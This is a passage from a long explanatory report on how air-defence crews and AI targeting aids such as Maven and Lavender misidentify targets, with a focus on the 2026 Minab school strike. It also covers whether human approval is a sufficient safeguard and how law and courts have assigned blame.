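The most direct remedy is to put civil flights on the crew's display. A flight plan lists an aircraft's route and expected departure time, and the transponder code links the plan to a radar track. The data only needs to flow from civil controllers to the launcher, so an army can use it without revealing where its launchers are. A small ADS-B receiver on the vehicle would keep working if the link to headquarters failed.

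Designers would have to match the two sources carefully. If the SA-15 near Tehran had carried such a receiver, its display would have shown Flight 752 to the south-east and an unexplained radar track to the south-west. Software that compared only positions would have reported that the track matched no airliner, and the operator might have become more certain that it was hostile. But both symbols would have had the same range, height and speed, and software that checked for this could have warned him that he was looking at one aircraft on a rotated display. A crew could run the same check by hand with any scheduled departure, and this crew could have used the flight that left at 05:39.

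Civil data can also be missing or wrong. Transponders fail and some small aircraft carry none, so the lack of a civil label should count as almost no evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Jamming corrupts the positions that airliners broadcast. These broadcasts, called ADS-B, are not authenticated, so an attacker could imitate an airliner, and a crew that held fire on every track with a civil label would be easy to deceive. A label deserves more trust when it matches a filed flight plan and a controller is talking to the pilot, because an attacker would have to fake all of this at once.

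The soldiers at Borris needed much less. The public website Flightradar showed the airliner over the range, and a guard could have checked the site on a phone.

### Clearing flights with the people who might fire

Iran coordinated its civil and military controllers that night. From about 04:00 the military had to approve every departure from the airport, and it approved Flight 752. The procedure failed because the military could approve a flight that the launcher's crew had not heard about.

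A safer rule would keep an aircraft on the ground until every launcher near its route has acknowledged the departure. If a link fails, no acknowledgement arrives, so the flight is delayed instead of endangered. The workload would have been manageable in Tehran, where 21 flights landed and nine took off in the six hours or so before Flight 752, or about five flights an hour. Arriving aircraft are harder to handle because they can't wait indefinitely, but controllers can divert them.

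This rule works only where one government controls both the airport and the launchers, as Iran did in Tehran and Russia did in Grozny. It would not have protected Flight 17, which was crossing a war zone where Ukraine directed civil traffic and its enemies had the launcher.

### Closing the airspace, and why states hesitate

Closing the airspace protects airliners even if the crew, the display and the data link all fail, but the closure has to cover the altitudes missiles can reach. Three days before the loss of Flight 17, Ukraine had closed the airspace over the fighting up to 32,000 feet. The airliner was flying 1,000 feet above that limit, well within the range of a Buk. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely.

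States have several reasons to keep their airspace open. They earn fees from airlines that fly over, and a closure strands passengers and forces long detours. A closure also amounts to a public admission that the government cannot keep its airspace safe. A state that is planning an attack may fear that a closure will reveal the plan. That could explain why Iran issued no warning before 02:00, but not why it let eight more flights leave between the attack and the departure of Flight 752, when the attack was no longer secret.

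Iran said it had left its airspace open because it had assessed the risk of misidentification as low. The Government of Canada's team called that assessment severely flawed and concluded that senior officials had put defence ahead of the safety of civil flights. Airlines could not assess the danger themselves, because only the military knew that there were missile launchers near the airport. Iran issued its first notices restricting the airspace at 09:19, three hours after the crash.

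Other governments can issue their own warnings. At 03:40, two and a half hours before Flight 752 took off, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from the airspace around Tehran, citing the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification". The order did not apply to Ukrainian airlines, and Ukraine International was not on the distribution list. Canada has since decided to make permanent an office that monitors conflicts and alerts civil aviation.

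Even after a prompt airspace closure, airliners take time to leave. Twenty minutes after the order, an airliner at cruising speed may have covered only 160 nautical miles, and some will still be on their way out. Until the last one has left, air defence crews need to know which tracks are airliners.

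## Do AI targeting aids show people what they need to judge a target?

Planners who choose ground targets often have days or months, while an air defence crew has minutes. But like missile crews who have shot down airliners, planners can strike civilians because they never received the facts that would have identified the target. On 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The US military's main target database still listed the site as a naval facility, and planners had prepared their target list with Maven, an AI-enabled system.

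### What the aids do

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to detect objects in drone video. A model trained on labelled images marks shapes that look like tanks, for example, and gives each a score. The score measures how closely the shape resembles the training images, not how likely the object is to be a lawful target. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A commander cannot tell from these figures how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank.

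The current version, Maven Smart System, does much more. The Palantir Technologies software combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff coordinate operations from targeting to command, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using the system to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

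Preparing a target list includes assessing how well each site fits the aims of the operation. A high rank therefore means that the site would be useful to destroy if its label is right, but it is not evidence that the label is right.

Language models can also condense a stack of intelligence reports into a paragraph. This saves reading time, but the summary may leave out a qualification such as "last confirmed in 2019", and a commander who reads only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing.

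There is less public evidence about AI aids for air and naval defence. In 2021 the Royal Navy tested two of them on warships during a live-fire exercise. Startle monitored the air picture and alerted operators to possible threats, while Sycoiea helped to identify incoming missiles and recommended weapons against them. The navy said the aids helped its crews recognise missiles faster. It does not appear to have published how often the aids flagged harmless aircraft as possible threats.

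### The Kabul strike of 2021

An American drone destroyed a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021. As far as is publicly known, no AI system had nominated the car as a target. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts noticed one at a compound they associated with the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and drones followed it for about eight hours.

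The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was driving colleagues around the city. The analysts saw men handle a bag they found suspicious and load containers they took for explosives. The containers most probably held water. The missile hit the car in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his conclusions that November. He found no violation of the law, but he did find errors in how the strike was carried out, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. The strike team missed the child, which Said thought was easy to do unless someone was looking for one. He recommended that such teams share information better and that someone be assigned to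 challenge their conclusions.

The analysts in Kabul had live video of the target, which planners often lack. They went wrong because they started with a description that fitted a great many cars in the city, and then interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Faster object detection would not have corrected that mistake, but software that drew attention to the child might have, if someone had then had the time and authority to stop the strike.

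### One nomination, from record to approval

The military once had good reason to class the land in Minab as a military site, because it was part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy compound. By about 2017, the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

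The official record was in MIDB, an American military database created in the 1980s that often relies on manual data entry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also by Bloomberg, reports that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool not connected to MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

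Before the war, staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets. The Guards' navy was a high priority for them, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to draw up a target list, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally helped review a target before a crew launches the weapon. The table sets out what they needed to know about this site.

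| What an approver needed | What existed before the strike | What is publicly known about whether it reached the approver |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the label | A database entry for a Guards facility | The label did, but nobody has said whether the evidence behind it did |
| The age of the evidence | Imagery that planners had reportedly not updated for seven years | Some staff expected Maven to flag stale information |
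| Confidence in the label | No published figure | Unknown |
| Contrary evidence | The analyst's remark of 2019 | It did not |
| Signs of civilians | Walls, play markings, a website and a public map | No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site |

The seven-year figure, from The New York Times, does not by itself explain the mistake. An image from early 2019 would have shown the school, since the walls and play markings were already there. Newer photographs would have helped only if someone had compared them with the label. The analyst who looked closely recognised that the site had changed.

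The age of the evidence still matters, because even an unchanged record becomes less reliable over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a label was 95% likely to be right when an analyst entered it, and that 1% of sites change their use each year. After seven years, 93% of sites will still have their original use, so the label is only about 89% likely to be right. A screen that shows the original 95% without its date overstates how reliable the label is now.

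Some of the available checks depended on the faulty record. MIDB is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists (places that forces must not hit). Software that compared the two kinds of list would have found no conflict at Minab if nobody had registered the school as a school. Combining 150 inputs does not solve this problem unless one of them contains the correction.

Commanders could also order target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to the Los Angeles Times, Centcom vetted targets before the war, so either the reviewers didn't check this site or they missed the school.

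The weaknesses in the data went back years. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical targets there. The Pentagon has been working on a more automated replacement for MIDB, called MARS, but it is years behind schedule. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source.

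### What inquiries have found about the strikes in Iran

The Pentagon has published no findings about Minab. Nearly everything known about its inquiry comes from officials who asked not to be named, some of whom worked on it. They told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October 2026 a Pentagon official still described the investigation as ongoing, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections. The military also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

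The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran is the only inquiry to have published findings. On 17 September it announced "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February, the one in Minab and another in the city of Lamerd. That is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not legally binding. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door, so the central question is how the building was identified.

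According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also concluded that American forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the strike was not based only on the database entry. Someone approving it would have needed to know when the source placed the commander there, and whether "the site" meant the school or the neighbouring base. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

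The US government rejects these conclusions. The State Department gives the report no credibility, noting that the Trump administration has withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission. President Donald Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened at the school. But Bloomberg's sources say some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

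Sources disagree on the death toll. The Bloomberg reports of September and October give more than 150 dead in Minab, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media gave 168. The UN mission counted at least 178 deaths in the two strikes together. If 22 of them were in Lamerd, as Gulf News reports, at least 156 were in Minab.

The mission found that missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area in Lamerd. Centcom denies launching any strikes into the city that day. No published account connects this attack with Maven or old data, so it should not count as an example of either.

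Old data is the best-supported cause of the Minab strike, because satellite images confirm what officials have told reporters and the UN mission came to a similar view. There is also a good case for human error, since several people had a chance to correct the record, though this rests on anonymous accounts. The evidence that AI contributed comes from unnamed officials, and nobody has published the system's logs or said what the approver saw on the screen.

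### How Maven may have contributed

The military had classified the site as a Guards facility years before entering it into Maven. Staff compiling a list by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. No published evidence suggests that software identified the building as a naval base from an image, or that it decided on the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that humans kept the final decision about what to strike and when.

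The officials said that some personnel relied too heavily on the system, particularly by expecting it to warn them of stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true. Software can work as its makers intended while its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. They then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record is sound. This is an omission error, like those the students made with the unreliable monitor, and USS Gettysburg's crew misread a missing IFF reply in much the same way. A label reading "age not checked" would at least have shown Centcom's staff that they still had to check the age themselves.

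Speed probably mattered too. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven made it practical to prepare so many targets quickly. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to match the output of a cell of some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. She was comparing output, not accuracy. With a smaller cell, far fewer people look at each target, so fewer could notice a playground.

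A basic check would have been fairly quick. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare one target with a recent image and a public map, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. Ten analysts could finish in 25 hours each, while one analyst working 40 hours a week would need more than six weeks.

Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon had expanded such teams after the Kabul strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a strategy launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks more deeply before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the units. According to the Los Angeles Times, the combined staff of several units fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people.

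Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Officials from the Pentagon's inquiry said it was unclear whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised questions about the Minab site. They said nobody from the team had reviewed it, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. It seems likely that a review would have raised questions, because reviews normally include mapping the civilian surroundings and the school was on a public map. But a larger team would have made no difference if commanders had still left it out.

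### The claims about Lavender

The most serious claims about AI target nomination concern people rather than buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of an Israeli military system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and had direct experience with AI in targeting.

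By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said they were not required to examine the intelligence the software had used to select a target.

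Checking the target's sex could catch an obvious mistake, since these groups have few women in their armed wings, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male civilian who had a similar name or had received a militant's old phone. The officers said such errors occurred. To judge the case, an officer would have needed to know which facts had produced the rating, how recent they were and whether anything contradicted them. If the officers' account is right, the procedure did not require anyone to check these things.

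According to the same sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found the system was right about 90% of the time. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, some 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be only about 3 percentage points either way. The greater difficulty is deciding who counts as a correct identification. One of the sources said the training data had included people he would not have called militants, such as civil defence workers. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted such people as correct identifications.

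The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

The two sides therefore agree that software brought together intelligence about individuals, but disagree about what officers did with it. The accounts of six people with first-hand experience are substantial evidence, but they cannot show how often 20-second approvals happened across the army. Nor does the military's description of its rules show whether officers followed them. Records of how long officers kept each file open, and what they read, could settle much of the dispute, but no such records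 are public.

### Can these aids spare civilians?

The argument for AI aids starts from the failures in Kabul and Minab, where people overlooked a child on a video and left a correction in an unconnected tool. Software could plausibly have caught either mistake. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, at the American research organisation CNA, argued in 2022 that AI could warn a strike team about civilians it had overlooked. AI could also compare a recent image of a target with the one planners had used and point out the differences.

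An automated comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, would be even simpler. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are outdated, and that the software flags eight of them and 5% of the other 990. Analysts would then have about 58 sites to examine. At 15 minutes each, this would take roughly 14½ hours, far less time than a small staff would need to check all 1,000.

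Two outdated targets would remain in this example, and staff might look at them less carefully because the software had not flagged them. A public map can also be wrong, and an enemy could add a false school to protect a real base. The check is still worth using as long as a person investigates any conflict it finds and staff do not treat an unflagged site as cleared.

The evidence that such tools work is thin. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many it found or missed, or how many false alarms it raised. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that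 the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up its work on civilian harm, while cutting key staff and scrapping a database of records. An assistant may help analysts find a relevant report sooner, but only if the report is still in a system it can search.

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that AI aids could help commanders protect civilians by giving them better information. It is concerned that poor or unrepresentative data will lead to wrong outputs, that users will be unable to tell how the system produced them, and that pressure to act faster will lead people to defer to the machine. It wants people to keep making the judgements that the laws of war require. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, who study those laws, argued in 2024 that the pursuit of speed leaves less time for precautions that protect civilians.

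Speed could in principle help with those precautions, because software that prepares a list in minutes leaves staff hours to examine the targets on it. Before the strikes on Iran, the order to attack so many sites at once appears to have used up that time. The number of strikes also matters when judging any claim that AI makes strikes more precise. If an aid halved the civilians killed per strike but allowed commanders to launch three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. No military appears to have published the figures needed to make that comparison.

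## Is human approval a sufficient safeguard, and who answers when it fails?

After American missiles destroyed the school in Minab, the head of US Central Command said that humans had kept the final decision about what to strike. In June 2026 a Pentagon official similarly told Bloomberg that when AI is used in targeting, a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both were relying on a common argument for automated weapons, that software may find a target, label it and recommend an attack as long as a person decides whether to fire.

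### Four premises

Human approval works as a safeguard only if the person giving it can stop a wrong attack. To do that, they need time to think, the relevant information, an understanding of what the system will do, and real freedom to refuse.

The captain of USS Vincennes had less than one minute to decide whether to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, by his regional commander's estimate, although the ship had detected the aircraft much earlier. The person who gives the approval can have almost no time to decide even when the crew has had several minutes.

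The people who approved the Minab strike had far more time, but it did not help them, because an analyst had recorded the change to the site in a tool that was not connected to the target database.

If Hawley's account of the loss of the Navy F/A-18 in 2003 is right, an officer in a Patriot control centre ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready without realising that they would fire at once. He had full authority over the weapon, but his order had a result he did not intend.

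Freedom to refuse depends on personal danger as well as authority, because it is much harder to refuse when you expect to die if you are wrong. According to Riggs's unnamed sources, the Patriot battery that held its fire that night was well to the south, whereas the crew that fired believed the missile was coming at them.

If each of these four conditions holds in 90% of decisions, independently of the others, all four hold in about 66% of decisions (0.9⁴). The true share may be higher, because failures tend to occur together (a crew short of time also gathers less information), but it cannot exceed 90%.

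In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls an inattentive supervisor "the illusion of human judgment". Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admits in the same article that designers who don't know how to automate something hand control back to a person, even if that person may have no chance of succeeding.

Approval still has some value. Patriot crews refused several false targets in 2003, and a fully automatic battery might have fired on them. But a person's approval is weak evidence of a sound decision unless we also know what that person could see and do.

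### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

Some campaigners and governments want to write such conditions into law as "meaningful human control", a term the civil society organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Bode and Watts examined 28 air defence systems, and studied in detail four that had shot down civil or friendly aircraft. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding. Armed forces have also handed one task after another to machines, so control now means less than it once did. Bode and Watts argue that decades of use have made this reduced role seem normal, though nobody formally decided it was acceptable.

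They would require that, at the moment of a specific decision, the operator understand the situation and how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice and abort. They do not list time as a requirement, although the operator needs it to scrutinise the choice. Their case studies are all failures, so they cannot show how often human control works.

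The American standard is looser. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person approving each shot. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

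| | Meaningful human control, as Bode and Watts define it | Appropriate levels of human judgment, in the US directive |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must judge | At the specific decision to use force | Possibly only when deploying the weapon |
| What the operator must know | How the system selects targets, its weaknesses and the situation | The system's capabilities, the tactics for using it and the rules that apply |
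| How people can check the machine | The operator can scrutinise its choice of target | "Relevant personnel" can audit and explain its technology and data |
| Legal status | A proposed treaty obligation | Department policy, which the department can rewrite |

The two are more alike on displays and training than their names suggest. Under the directive, a display must give operators "transparent feedback on system status", and the armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement. USS Gettysburg's screens sometimes showed old IFF data without warning, so they did not meet the display requirement.

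Other governments also use flexible wording. According to The Cove, Britain's armed forces work under "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Flexibility is useful because one fixed amount of human involvement would not suit both a ship's last-ditch gun and a drone that searches for vehicles over several hours. But it also makes a breach hard to prove.

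### When waiting for a person costs lives

The main reply to demands for closer human control is that missiles do not wait. The curve of the earth hides a low missile from a ship until it is close. With both heights in metres, a radar's horizon in kilometres is roughly

distance = 4.12 × (√height of radar + √height of missile)

A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 93 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 31 seconds at 900 metres per second. If approval takes 15 seconds, it uses about half the time the crew has against the faster missile.

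We can compare the lives lost and saved by waiting for human approval, using invented probabilities. Suppose that waiting lowers the chance of stopping a missile from 90% to 70%, and that a hit kills 37 people, as the attack on USS Stark did. Waiting then loses an average of 7.4 lives for each real missile. Suppose also that the system sometimes labels an airliner as a missile, that the airliner carries 290 people, as Flight 655 did, and that the approver recognises half of these mistakes. Waiting then saves an average of 145 lives for each mislabelled airliner. Under these assumptions, waiting saves more lives than it loses if more than about 5% of the contacts labelled as missiles are airliners. If the approver recognises only one mistake in ten, that threshold rises to about 20%.

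A poor human check can be worse than none during a heavy missile attack. This is a good argument for automatic fire against fast, low contacts over open sea, where few airliners could be mistaken for them, but a weak one for automatic fire against a contact climbing out of an airport.

Senior Pentagon officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the services field it. American policy exempts a weapon from this review if an operator supervises it and it defends a base or a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as its targets are objects and not people. Patriot and shipborne guns are used this way. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, but the crew must deal with whatever the computer has labelled a missile. In 2003 a Patriot computer misidentified an RAF Tornado as the kind of urgent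 threat the exemption describes.

### American policy and the UN talks in 2026

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but NDTV reports that it does not include any.

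In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest the department has published. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

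A US Senate committee has tried to define human judgement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft defence bill would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, enough data for its controllers to monitor it, and records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The committee finished the draft on 10 June, and it has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the weapons testing office that would have to check them faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

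AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI supplier Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

States have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that governmental experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but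 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

Even a strong treaty might have prevented few of the errors described here. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but a person approved the shots at Flight 752, the Tornado and Gettysburg's own jets. A treaty would cover these cases only if it also set a standard for the quality of the human decision, as Bode and Watts propose.

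### What the law requires before an attack

Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The most detailed rule is in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

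"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances, so a captain with one minute to decide has to do less than a planner with a month. If an officer can make one more radio call without endangering his ship, he should make it, but he need not wait for certainty while a missile approaches.

These rules protect civilians and do not cover a crew that mistakenly fires on its own side's aircraft, so the losses of the Tornado and the American fighters fall mainly under national military law.

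Lawyers judge a mistake by what the person knew, or should have found out, when he acted. The usual precedent is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet forces were close behind. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him at the time. Many lawyers conclude from this case and later practice that mistakenly attacking civilians does not breach the law of war if the mistake was honest and reasonable.

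An honest mistake can still be unreasonable. The operator who fired on Flight 752 may sincerely have believed it was a cruise missile, but the aircraft was climbing steadily, which cruise missiles seldom do. His sincerity would matter most in a criminal court, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough, while the statute of the International Criminal Court sets a stricter test, and carelessness alone meets neither standard.

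Aviation law offers a third standard. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It contains no explicit exception for mistakes, though lawyers disagree about whether one applies. Shooting down a civil aircraft by mistake could therefore break aviation law without being a war crime.

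### Can a poor display or an untrained crew breach the duty?

A crew with a misleading screen, 40 seconds to decide and no training in false alarms may do everything feasible to check its target and still destroy an airliner. If conduct is judged only at the moment of firing, nobody has broken the law. The armed force would even benefit from its own neglect, because poorer displays and training reduce what its crews can feasibly check.

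Lawyers can avoid this result by applying the duty to earlier decisions. Article 57 binds people who plan attacks as well as those who carry them out, and it covers the choice of weapon. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them. On that view, the law can judge an officer's earlier decision to put a launcher beside a busy airport without access to flight data.

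No treaty obliges a state to buy the best available display, and poorer countries may lawfully defend themselves with old equipment. Training is always imperfect too, so if every shortfall were a breach, no army could lawfully fight. The case for a breach is strongest when commanders knew of a specific defect and had a practical way to deal with it. By that test, Iran looks worse than the launcher's operator, because its authorities could have stopped departures or told the crew about each one. Iran had a separate duty, under a rule widely accepted as customary law, to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations.

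The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to Flight 17 in July 2025. It thought that whoever fired had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it still held Russia responsible for violating the right to life. One reason was that Russia had taken no steps to ensure that the launcher's users could identify military targets accurately. This is the clearest ruling so far that a state can be at fault for how it deploys an air defence weapon, even if the person who fires it makes an honest mistake.

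### How blame was assigned

Governments and courts have dealt with the losses of Flights 655, 752 and 17 very differently.

| Case | Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | Settlement between the United States and Iran, 1996 | The United States paid $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims and admitted no legal liability |
| Flight 752 | Military court in Tehran, 2023 | The launcher's commander received a 13-year sentence, and nine others one to three years |
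| Flight 752 | Ontario courts, 2021 to 2025 | Iran owed C$107 million to the families of six victims, and the airline could not limit its own liability |
| Flight 17 | Dutch criminal court, 2022 | Three men received life sentences in their absence, and a fourth was acquitted |
| Flight 17 | Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), May 2025 | Russia had breached its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft |

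The settlement over Flight 655 gave the families an average of about $249,000 per victim. It also ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, so the judges never ruled on whether the crew's mistake excused the United States. The Navy disciplined no one on the ship, and its captain later received a medal for his time in command.

The Iranian court that heard the Flight 752 case put most of the blame on the man at the launcher. An Ontario judge ruled in 2021 that the shootdown was an intentional act of terrorism. Iran did not take part in that case, so nobody challenged the evidence, and the Canadian government's forensic team found no proof that the shootdown was planned. In August 2025 Ontario's appeal court upheld a separate ruling against Ukraine International Airlines, which had failed to show that it was not negligent in letting the flight depart. The airline may therefore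 have to pay families in full, while Iran disputes its own liability. In March 2025 the ICAO Council agreed to hear a claim against Iran by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice in April, and Russia appealed there in September against the council's decision on Flight 17.

The Dutch judges convicted men who had helped to obtain the launcher and put it to use, without needing to identify who fired it. They held that mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft was no defence, because the men were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot down a military aircraft either. A uniformed crew defending its own country could rely on that right, so the judgment is a poor guide to cases like Flight 655.

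### Operators and commanders

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that operators often take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, blaming the operator protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Its autopilot disconnected after the airspeed readings failed, and the startled pilots stalled the aircraft. According to Breaking Defense, they had experienced the emergency flight mode only in simulations, but much of the public criticism fell on them.

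Iran's treatment of the launcher's commander fits her argument well. The US Navy's handling of the Gettysburg incident partly fits, since the Navy blamed training and cohesion in its public summary and left out the IFF and Link 16 faults. Vincennes does not fit, because nobody was punished, and neither do the Patriot losses of 2003, after which US Central Command took no disciplinary action. In the American cases, it has been more common for no individual to answer publicly.

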